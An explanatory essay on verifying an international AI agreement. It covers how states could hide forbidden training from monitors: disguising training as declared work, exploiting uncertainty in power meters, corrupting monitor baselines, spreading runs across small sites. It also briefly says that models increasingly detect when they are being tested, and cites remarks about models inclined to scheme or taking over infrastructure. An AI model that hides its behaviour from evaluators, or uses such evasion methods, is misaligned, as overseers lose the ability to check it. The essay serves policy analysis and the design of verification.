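Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers relevant to frontier AI. The count falls to thousands if it includes only technical staff at the leading companies, and rises to tens of millions if it includes every software engineer and everyone who works for an AI chip company. At the lower figures, intelligence agencies would have a manageable list of people to watch. The builders and technicians who may also see a secret site are harder to list.

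Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Nuclear safeguards do not protect informants from their own governments, so the draft agreement adds protection and asylum. Scher suggests extending asylum to the informant's family and perhaps offering money, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Governments may dislike the idea of rewards because it looks like paying their citizens to betray them.

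Even a generous whistleblower programme may not persuade the right person to speak. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that its success depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. A government can choose loyal staff and tell them that the rival is cheating too, as the KGB told Soviet biologists. It can also divide the work so that the people who maintain the cooling do not know what the chips compute. Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers because states would sign such an agreement only if fear of AI were widespread. This is plausible for the population as a whole, but a secret project would recruit people who did not share that fear.

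Inspectors could interview researchers instead of waiting for them to come forward. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors question staff at the facilities they visit. Scher mentions that a researcher's own government might oversee interviews to prevent misconduct, but the government's presence would also discourage honest answers. Polygraphs would not solve this, since scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

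Secret projects may also eventually need fewer people. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share, and perhaps all, of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect. A project that once needed hundreds of researchers might then need mainly chips and a small trusted staff, which would remove many potential informants.

### A model that nobody publishes

Several past violators left physical traces, such as CFC-11 in the air or specks of plutonium on equipment. A forbidden training run leaves only waste heat, which legal computing also produces. Russia had to flight-test the 9M729 missile where American sensors could track it, but a developer can test a model on the same servers that trained it.

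Inspectors could test models for abilities that the declared training does not explain, but Scher points out that they would have no model to test if the whole project were secret. Even for a public model, the results would be inconclusive, because researchers cannot predict well what abilities a given amount of compute will produce, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. A surprisingly high score would justify an investigation but would not prove a violation.

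If a secret model's weights were never published, outsiders could not search them for traces of the training hardware, like those of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. If a government used the model for hacking or weapons research, others might eventually notice the results. By then the government would already have gained the advantage the agreement was meant to deny it.

### Forbidden work in a declared data centre

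A state could avoid having to hide a building by training the model in a data centre that inspectors already visit. Iraq did something similar when its scientists secretly made plutonium in a reactor under safeguards. To prevent this, the operator would have to log what its chips do, and inspectors would have to check the log.

Scher and Thiergart describe a form of compute accounting in which the operator shows that too little chip time remains for a forbidden training run. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can confirm how 7 million of those hours were used, the chips could have performed about 2.9 × 10^23 operations in the remaining 200,000, at 40% of peak speed. This is less than a third of the draft's limit. But a violator could save its progress and continue the next month, and four months of unexplained time would be enough to exceed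 the limit.

Inspectors could confirm the log by repeating a sample of the work on other chips and comparing the results. They would need a computing cluster that both sides trust not to leak the operator's models and code. Scher and Thiergart consider such a cluster very difficult to provide.

Network traffic could also reveal a secret training run. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large updates to its weights, whereas a model that answers users mostly receives and sends text. Devices called network taps could copy this traffic and compare it with the log. They have to intercept all or almost all of it, according to MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), because the operator could otherwise use an unmonitored connection. Inspectors could also limit the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example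 of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group but outside links too slow for efficient training.

### What power measurements can show

A power meter outside the chips is harder for an operator to manipulate than software inside them. But *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), which measured Nvidia A100 chips, found that total power is a poor measure of how much computing took place. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the data and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator could do its declared work more efficiently than inspectors expect and use the saved energy for hidden work.

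The hidden work has to fit within both the spare energy and the spare time. If *h* is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses, the two limits, as shares of that capacity, are:

*energy limit = h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26*

*time limit = 2 × (1 − h)*

A declared operation uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and a hidden one uses at least 0.51. If the chip spends a fraction *h* of the period on declared work, uncertainty about the energy used by that work could conceal hidden work of up to 2.14*h*, where 1 is the amount of declared work the chip could do in the whole period. Uncertainty about the chip's idle power could conceal another 0.26. More declared work therefore makes it possible to conceal more hidden work, but it leaves less time to do it. The remaining time allows at most 2(1 − *h*), because simpler arithmetic can run twice as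 fast. The energy and time limits are equal at *h* = 0.42, where the meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do if it spent the whole period on declared work.

This is a cautious upper limit, because it assumes that every uncertain quantity favours the violator at once. Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that could hide at least 41%. With the strictest additional checks, including repeating the declared work, they reduced the upper limit to 5.9%. Even if that lower limit also held at a site with 100,000 H100s, inspectors still could not rule out 10^24 hidden operations in two days.

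The pattern of the current over time reveals more about a chip's work than the total current does. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 24 November 2026) reports a test that used a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and standing idle. Software learned the electrical pattern of these activities from recordings that included no examples of training, then flagged any five-second period that did not match.

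Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current, including training disguised in five ways. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the periods that contained training. When it ran continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of training that alternated with declared work, after a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

Earlier detectors learned from examples of training and reached 97% to 98% accuracy, but one of them detected only 43% of training when the operator used an unfamiliar disguise. Kimpson's approach should be harder to fool, because to escape detection, hidden work must look like the declared work, not just unlike training. But the test did not include the disguise that had previously caused the most trouble, and nobody adapted the five disguises to evade this detector.

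The method depends heavily on the original recordings. If they leave out some of the declared work, the monitor raises constant alarms, so inspectors at least know that something is wrong. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may later fail to flag training. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings and test the monitor by running training themselves. Even this might not be enough, since a corrupted monitor can still detect ordinary training while missing a disguised run.

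It is also unclear how often the method would raise false alarms in a real data centre. Most of the 8.8 hours were idle time, with only 0.475 hours of text generation. There were no alarms during text generation, but with so little data the true rate could be as high as:

*−ln(0.05) / 0.475 ≈ 6.3 alarms an hour*

Even at one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 10,000 chips would have more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. An alarm shows only that a chip did something undeclared, which may be innocent. Kimpson tested one chip running a model with 168 million weights, far smaller than a frontier model. An operator that serves many models would have to record the pattern of each kind of work.

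### Training spread over small sites

Developers normally put their chips close together because the chips exchange updates at almost every step. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps and then send a compressed summary of the changes, which the sites average. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated this with sites of at most 16 H100-equivalents, the largest size that the draft agreement leaves unregistered. The simulation assumed ordinary internet connections and runs of up to two years.

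| Effective size of run (FLOP) | Sites | Computing left after losses from spreading it out | Ordinary run that gives an equally good model | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 80% | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 | 34 | 37% | 6.4 × 10^24 | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 625 | 15% | 1.2 × 10^25 | $441 million |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 39% | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion |

A developer using small sites could exceed a legal limit cheaply, but reaching the frontier would be expensive. A run of 10^26 FLOP spread across such sites would produce a model only as good as one from an ordinary run with about a fifth of the compute, mainly because small sites lack the memory for a larger model. These figures extrapolate from published experiments to untested scales, and better methods could reduce the losses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training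 keeps improving, frontier runs could become physically hard to detect within a decade.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes that states also register any site with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory. It estimates that this would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and require five times as many sites. MIRI argues that a violator could not keep tens of thousands of sites secret, since technicians would have to visit each one. This is convincing for the largest runs, but a run of 10^25 FLOP would need only about 170 sites if the same fivefold increase applied. A run of 10^24 FLOP could still use two sites, which already comply with the new limit.

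Chip accounting has a similar weakness. The 10^26 run would use about 75,000 chips, and inspectors might well notice that many missing from their totals. But the 10^25 run would use about 540, which inspectors could easily mistake for a counting error.

Inspectors who suspected a site would still need permission to enter it. The draft agreement requires a state to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But every request needs the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory.

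### Research that needs few chips

Limits on research would be even harder to check than limits on training. Scher cites an analysis of the new methods behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of those methods with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips this small.

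Such research becomes easier to detect as it grows. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. If inspectors monitored most large data centres, they could review the code of every training run there for unfamiliar methods. A secret laboratory that made a discovery would then risk exposure by using it on declared chips. These reviews would not help if the state also had a large hidden data centre.

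Scher lists 28 ways to verify or support limits on research. At known AI companies, software could screen code and experiment records and report only suspicious findings. Auditors could also work on site, as inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. For secret projects, Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective. Researchers tend to keep notes, which inspectors could find or an agency could steal, as Israeli agents did with Iran's nuclear archive.

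A ban might also deter people from doing frontier research. Scher guesses that it would cut such research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls this speculative. Companies and universities would have good reason to obey the law, but researchers working secretly for their own government would have much less to fear from it.

### Why access also reveals secrets

Most of these checks require a state to let its rivals learn something about its computing. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is one reason arms control is rare. A state needs enough information to be sure that its rival is complying, but the same information can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a war. This tradeoff is worst when outside monitoring is not enough and forbidden work takes place alongside legitimate secret work. Iran makes a version of this argument, saying that inspections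 could help the United States choose targets.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an imagined agreement under which the United States and China must declare large training runs in advance. To check a declaration, inspectors might ask how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could also reveal how quickly the country can assemble computing power, which sites support its military and how its leading laboratories work. AI increases this risk, because a rival could store data that looks harmless and analyse it later with better models.

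Daley describes a cycle in which a state withholds information because it fears spying. Its rival becomes less sure that the state is complying, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, which increase the fear of spying. Better detectors may not end the cycle, since the analysis used to detect violations can also reveal secrets. How much doubt is acceptable is partly a political choice. In 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, but neither number came from a purely technical calculation.

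The argument assumes that both sides want to be warned of what the other is doing. If a lead in AI could bring lasting dominance, the leading country would have little reason to accept monitoring, however well the monitoring protected secrets.

Engineers hope to reduce the conflict with methods that confirm a claim without revealing the information behind it. For example, a secure device beside a chip could compare the chip's memory with the declared work and report only whether they match. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* outlines a similar system that rival states could add to existing data centres. Daley wants such systems to let the inspected state check exactly what information leaves the site. In recent research, confidential methods reduced leaks in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that they would withstand a determined government.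 Even a series of yes-or-no answers could reveal a laboratory's schedule if a rival combined them with satellite images and other data.

This reply is fairly strong for declared data centres, where both sides know which chips to check, but much weaker for hidden ones. An online version of Cankaya's proposal, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, treats data centres unknown to the inspectors as outside its scope. Inspectors searching for those may have to enter military bases and other secret sites, and a device attached to known chips cannot stop them from seeing other secrets there.

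### How the signals compare

These ratings compare the signs of a secret training run with the evidence available in the historical cases. They are judgements, and several would change with the size of the run.

| Signal | Historical counterpart | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large buildings | Syria's reactor, Biopreparat's institutes | Similar | Satellites can photograph the site but cannot show what happens inside |
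| Power and cooling | Iraq's calutrons | Stronger for large sites | Analysts now know what equipment to look for, though legal data centres have it too |
| Specialised equipment | Iran's centrifuge parts | Stronger | Few factories make advanced chips, but China's own production is hard to check from outside |
| Insiders | Pasechnik, Taiwan's Colonel Chang | Similar, may weaken | A large project needs many people, but AI could replace some of them |
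| Notes and files | Iran's nuclear archive | Similar | Researchers keep records that others could steal or find |
| Escaping material | CFC-11, anthrax spores, plutonium particles | Weaker | Heat from forbidden training is the same as heat from legal computing |
| Tests of the product | 9M729 flights | Weaker | A developer can test a model without leaving the data centre |
| Checks at declared sites | IAEA checks of nuclear material | Weaker now, could become stronger | Monitoring could be continuous, but the most promising test covered one chip |
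| Small-scale research | Iran's early centrifuge work | Weaker | Useful experiments may need fewer than eight H100s and no unusual building |

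## Whether detection would come in time

Weak signs can still expose a secret AI project if it has to stay hidden for long enough. A single training run takes a few months, but the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2040*, estimates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive lead. Both figures could be right, because a run is only one step in the research that produces a better model.

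### A three-month run and a six-year lag

Outsiders took a median of six years to reach a finding in the eleven treaty cases. In that time a state could complete 24 consecutive three-month training runs. The fastest discoveries took weeks or months, but under unusual conditions. Inspectors uncovered Iraq's calutrons within 51 days of starting to search, in a country that had just lost a war. A US official accused DeepSeek of using banned chips two to three months after the probable start of training, but DeepSeek was a well-known company that intended to release its model. Unemployment Labs published its technical evidence about that model seven months after the release, which is long enough to train a successor.

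Some proposals for AI involve similarly short periods. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a law that would make AI developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A developer that secretly skipped one wait would gain at most three months. If it skipped five in a row, it would be 300 to 450 days ahead, and if detection took as long as it did for past treaty violations, probably nobody would have noticed. That comparison is pessimistic, though, because Amodei also wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies, which could make detection faster.

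### How much compute could stay hidden

Under Plan A, the agreement that *AI 2040* recommends, the United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them to data centres that the other side can inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, gives the team's estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Most of these are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records would lead to the rest. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, report that about 99% of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centres that states could declare. This makes the 98.5% estimate more plausible, but a state could still move some chips out before the inspectors arrived.

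In the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, with roughly half of them used for AI research. The hidden share is therefore 0.25% of the world's total, not 1.5%. The 1.5% figure would be correct if it refers only to China's chips and China has about 33 million H100-equivalents.

A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work on superintelligence, guesses that chips equivalent to 10,000 to 500,000 H100s would escape monitoring, but says that nobody knows. A state could hide chips before the agreement took effect, or buy up gaming processors and modify them, though the second method would be easy to notice.

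These numbers look optimistic given how many chips are smuggled into China. Epoch AI's median estimate up to the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, which is higher than both. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, writes that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. But many of these chips would not be hidden under a treaty. The rented ones are in foreign data centres that their host countries could declare. A Chinese government that had signed an agreement could declare the smuggled ones too, though it is unclear how many it would keep back.

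Hidden chips also wear out. In an online discussion of *AI 2040*, a critic of the plan suggested that most break after about five years of use, although the researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute knows of no good estimate. If chips failed at a constant rate and lasted five years on average, a stock of 500,000 would shrink over ten years to:

*500,000 × exp(−10/5) ≈ 68,000*

### From hidden chips to a decisive lead

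A state could break an agreement with even the lowest estimated number of chips. At 40% of peak speed, it would take 10,000 H100s three days to pass the limit of 10^24 operations that Scher and colleagues proposed, and 500,000 under an hour and a half. But a forbidden run does not by itself give a state a dangerous lead, because developers improve their models through many experiments, and in the scenario the open projects have 200 times as many chips for research.

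*Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) gives a best guess that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI itself, would take six times as long with a tenth of the compute. The 80% range is 3.5 to 8 times.

The team's model divides a developer's chips among experiments, AI systems that do research, and final training runs, and cuts all three by the same proportion. With a tenfold cut, training immediately slows tenfold. Software also improves more slowly, because the project can run fewer experiments. But a slower project has more time to improve its software before it reaches each level of ability, so it needs less computing to get there, and the overall slowdown is less than tenfold.

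In this model the slowdown is a fixed power of the compute ratio. Since 10^0.78 is about 6, a 200-fold gap gives:

*200^0.78 ≈ 62*

A step that the open projects could complete in three months at full speed would then take the hidden one about 15 years, or between 4.5 and 30 years across the team's range. That fits the scenario's estimate of more than a decade, but the calculation treats all the world's research chips as one project. Compared with a single developer that has a fifth of those chips, the hidden project would be about 18 times slower and would take a little over four years to complete the same step. On the other hand, the model assumes one continuous training run, and real developers sometimes have to start again from nothing, which would set a small project back more.

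The scenario also makes these assumptions:

| Assumption | If it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Governments trace 98.5% of existing chips | The hidden project starts with more compute |
| Open developers improve their models mainly by adding chips, and less through algorithms that others can easily copy | Published methods speed up the hidden project |
| Developers eventually agree that they can prevent the theft of weights | A thief can skip years of work |
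| Regulators can limit distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers | The hidden project gains some of the same benefit without stealing anything |
| By 2040, better tools such as lie detectors can rule out hidden projects | A project that escapes early detection may survive until it succeeds |

The last assumption depends on future technology. Larsen writes that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and are still very uncertain.

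Whether a hidden project could take the lead also depends on how fast other projects advance. Under Plan A the open projects keep advancing for years, so a hidden project would start behind and fall further behind. If an agreement stopped all progress, the same project might eventually take the lead. A defender of Plan A argued in the online discussion that 100,000 hidden processors would give little advantage under the plan, but that after a long halt they might, by 2040, bring their owner within a few years of fully automating AI research. The critic replied that Plan A creates a different danger by filling the world with data centres, robots and drones that a secretly trained model could take over. After a halt, the critic argued, the hidden project would have to build these things itself, and others would probably notice.

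### Chances for three lengths of project

The treaty cases gave a hazard rate of about 0.125 a year. If several independent signals could each reveal a project, it has to escape all of them, so their rates add up:

*chance of detection by time t = 1 − exp(−(h₁ + h₂ + h₃) × t)*

Suppose that chip records, insiders and foreign intelligence each detect hidden AI projects at the full historical rate. This is generous, because the historical rate already reflects insiders and intelligence agencies combined. Together they give 0.375 a year, and over two years:

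*1 − exp(−0.375 × 2) ≈ 53%*

The last two columns of the table count only cases where others detect the project early enough to finish responding before it succeeds.

| Time the project needs | Historical rate | Three signals | Three signals, response takes 1 year | Three signals, response takes 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 22% | 53% | 31% | 0% |
| 10 years | 71% | 98% | 97% | 78% |

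The Soviet Union took roughly six years to agree to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar. If responses to violations were that slow, a ten-year project would probably still fail, but a three-month project would almost always succeed. To detect 90% of three-month projects before they finished, outsiders would need an average detection lag of about 40 days, and they would have to respond instantly. For ten-year projects, the average lag could be more than four years.

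An agreement can give inspectors more time by banning undeclared data centres. If a state needs 18 months to build one before a three-month run, the violation lasts 21 months. Inspectors would then detect 48% of such projects from the three signals, instead of 9%.

However, the signals would not really be independent. A government that can keep its purchases out of the chip records is probably also good at choosing loyal staff. If there is a one in four chance that it can defeat all three signals, the chance of detection within ten years falls from 98% to 73%, and waiting longer hardly raises it.

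The critic in the discussion of *AI 2040* thought it over 70% likely that espionage would uncover a covert project, but did not say how soon. A 70% chance within ten years implies a hazard rate of 0.12 a year, almost exactly the historical rate. The same chance within two years implies 0.6 a year, about five times the historical rate.

### What could shorten the project

Better algorithms let a developer produce the same model with fewer chips, and small groups can discover them. The researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cites early research finding that about two-thirds of recent algorithmic innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s, so controls on chips would block only about a third of such innovations. A commenter on *AI 2040* was much more reassuring, claiming that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Both claims can be true if a few discoveries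 that need many chips account for most of the progress.

Epoch AI measures the value of a discovery by its "compute-equivalent gain". A gain of 2 means that the new method gives the same result with half the compute. It quotes a remark by Amodei that AI companies often find gains of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and once in a while 10. For 500,000 chips to match 100 million, a hidden project would need two of the very large gains and one of the medium ones:

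*10 × 10 × 2 = 200*

It would also have to keep them secret, or the open projects would benefit as well.

Secrecy matters less if the danger comes from reaching a certain level of ability, whoever is ahead. In that case, every published discovery also brings the hidden project closer to that level. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10^28 operations today (an invented figure). Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of peak speed would need 79 years. If better algorithms halve the requirement every year, in a little over six years the same chips could train such a model in one year. Astral Codex Ten warns that once a university's hardware can train a dangerous model, no agreement between rivals could be verified, because anyone might be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Partly for this reason, Plan A aims to finish its work within a decade or two.

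Stolen weights could shorten the project much more suddenly. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, state cyber-espionage organisations can have more than 1,000 staff and run operations that last for years. While hackers attack a developer's networks, other agents can recruit its employees or tamper with its hardware. A successful theft would bring the hidden project level with the developer it robbed, but it would not provide more chips, so further research would still be slow. Theft is most dangerous when the open projects have paused at an agreed limit, as they do in Plan A in the mid-2030s, because then nobody is moving ahead of the thief.

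In the scenario, developers become confident in their defences against theft by January 2030. Larsen says the date is not essential, since they could stay paused for longer. But the plan needs them to agree eventually on whether theft is possible.

AI systems that do research would speed up hidden and open projects alike. The AI Futures Project's model already includes them, and a project with fewer chips can run fewer of them. Automation may do more harm by making violations harder to detect. The researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute guesses that if the 500 leading researchers stopped frontier work, algorithms would improve at about a third of their current rate. Inspectors could achieve a lot by tracking those 500 people, but only while humans are essential to the research. If a project needed so few people that insiders stopped being a useful signal, the chance of detecting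 it within two years would fall from 53% to 39%.

### After detection

The American strategist Fred Iklé argued in *After Detection—What?*, a 1961 article in *Foreign Affairs*, that a government tempted to cheat cares less about being discovered than about what others will do next. An agreement therefore needs states that are able and willing to respond to a breach, as well as instruments that can detect one. Iklé did not think world opinion would be enough. He expected democracies to hesitate because effective countermeasures are expensive and a violator can offer excuses that many people would like to believe.

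States hesitate even to ask for an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site in another member country, and the executive council needs a three-quarters majority to stop it. No state has used this right since the convention took effect in 1997. A request can damage relations and reveal what the accuser's intelligence agencies know. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the suspect has removed the evidence, the accuser looks foolish. The IAEA did not demand a special inspection when Syria refused it further access after 2008. The draft AI agreement would probably make inspections of the United States and China even less likely, since each could block them.

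According to one critique, *AI 2040* explains at length how governments would make their use of compute visible to each other, but it omits the other half of a deal, which is procedures for making decisions.

The critic in the online discussion invented a story about how this might go. An Indian company publishes a method that makes its model subtly smarter, but leaves out some details. Academics write to the American regulator, which has 200 staff and is also dealing with complaints about biased models and a floating data centre that harms fish. By the time its talks with India make progress, companies in Europe and the United States have probably copied the method. A month later, a report links the method to signs that models are becoming more inclined to scheme, and another month passes before the regulator calls the president. Governments in the story take months to react to a warning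 they have already received, even though nobody is running a secret data centre.

The researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects leaders who believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone to act much faster, starting with diplomacy and sanctions and, if these failed, destroying the violator's AI infrastructure. That may be right about leaders who are sure of both the danger and the violation. But a finding that a country has broken an agreement often rests on secret intelligence that others doubt, as scientists doubted the American account of Sverdlovsk for more than a decade.

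A late response also achieves less. One reader adapted the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of destroying 90% of the leading developer's compute and attacking the chip supply chain. In the model, an early strike delayed superintelligence by about 7.5 years, but a strike shortly before the end of training delayed it by only six months. After training, the violator could have copies of the weights elsewhere.

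### Responses agreed in advance

States can shorten the response lag by agreeing on some consequences beforehand. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did this with a "snapback" procedure. Any participant could report serious non-compliance to the UN Security Council, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not prevent the sanctions from returning by themselves.

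Iran began exceeding the nuclear deal's enrichment limits in July 2019, a year after the United States left the deal. Britain, France and Germany didn't start the procedure for restoring sanctions until August 2025, six years later. The sanctions then returned automatically a month later, in September.

Plan A relies on a harsher threat, "mutually assured compute destruction". Kokotajlo said in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox that if the agreement breaks down, the data centres built since it began should be destroyed, so that neither side can race ahead with the extra chips. Each country would therefore put its newest chips where the other could reach them. The threat could deter a government from openly abandoning the agreement, but it is less useful against a hidden project, which would keep running after the declared data centres were destroyed.

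Automatic responses also need reliable alarms. Suppose that inspectors check 500 data centres every month, and each check has a 1% chance of wrongly indicating a violation. Even if every state complied, there would be about 60 false alarms a year:

*500 × 12 × 0.01 = 60*

No government would accept sanctions on that basis. An alarm could safely trigger a small, reversible step, such as a visit within days or a temporary shutdown of one site. Governments would decide on harsher measures once they had better evidence.

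### How much verification is enough

Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, told the Senate in 1988 that verification of a missile treaty with the Soviet Union was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the Soviets the benefit. Under this standard, small violations could go undetected. If an AI agreement used the same standard, it could be acceptable for inspectors to miss 1,000 hidden H100s, even though these could exceed the draft's limit within a month. Inspectors would concentrate on finding the hundreds of thousands of chips that might produce a lead in AI.

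Panda and McKeon similarly warn against designing verification only for the worst case. A system that could catch a violator who never makes a mistake would need access that few states would grant, and insisting on such a system may leave everyone with no agreement and no inspections. Real violators make mistakes, as North Korea did when it let inspectors take samples at Yongbyon.

The warning is less persuasive to someone who believes that a single hidden project could kill everyone, because the worst case then matters most. A state can tolerate more cheating if small violations do only small harm, as is usually the case with chemical weapons or missiles. With AI, that is true only while a dangerous model needs far more compute than a state can hide.

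Imperfect detection can still deter a government that weighs the risks. Such a government should comply if:

*chance of timely detection × loss from the response > chance of escape × gain from cheating*

To deter a violation, the loss from being caught has to be about 0.9 times the gain if the chance of detection is 53%, and about ten times the gain if the chance is 9%. If the gain is lasting dominance, there may be no punishment large enough. Participants in the *AI 2040* discussion disagreed about whether governments would think this way. The critic expected both the United States and China to be too afraid of AI to attempt a covert project. Another participant replied that fear would only lead them to agree on a lower limit, and each could still gain an advantage by secretly exceeding it.

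Inspectors would also need to know how quickly a hidden project could progress. To estimate this, international authorities could run a supervised "shadow" project with as many chips as they think a violator might have hidden. The estimate would be like the IAEA's conversion time for nuclear material. The researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has mixed feelings about the idea. It resembles attacking one's own computer systems to find their weaknesses, but it could also lead the authorities to build what they were trying to prevent.
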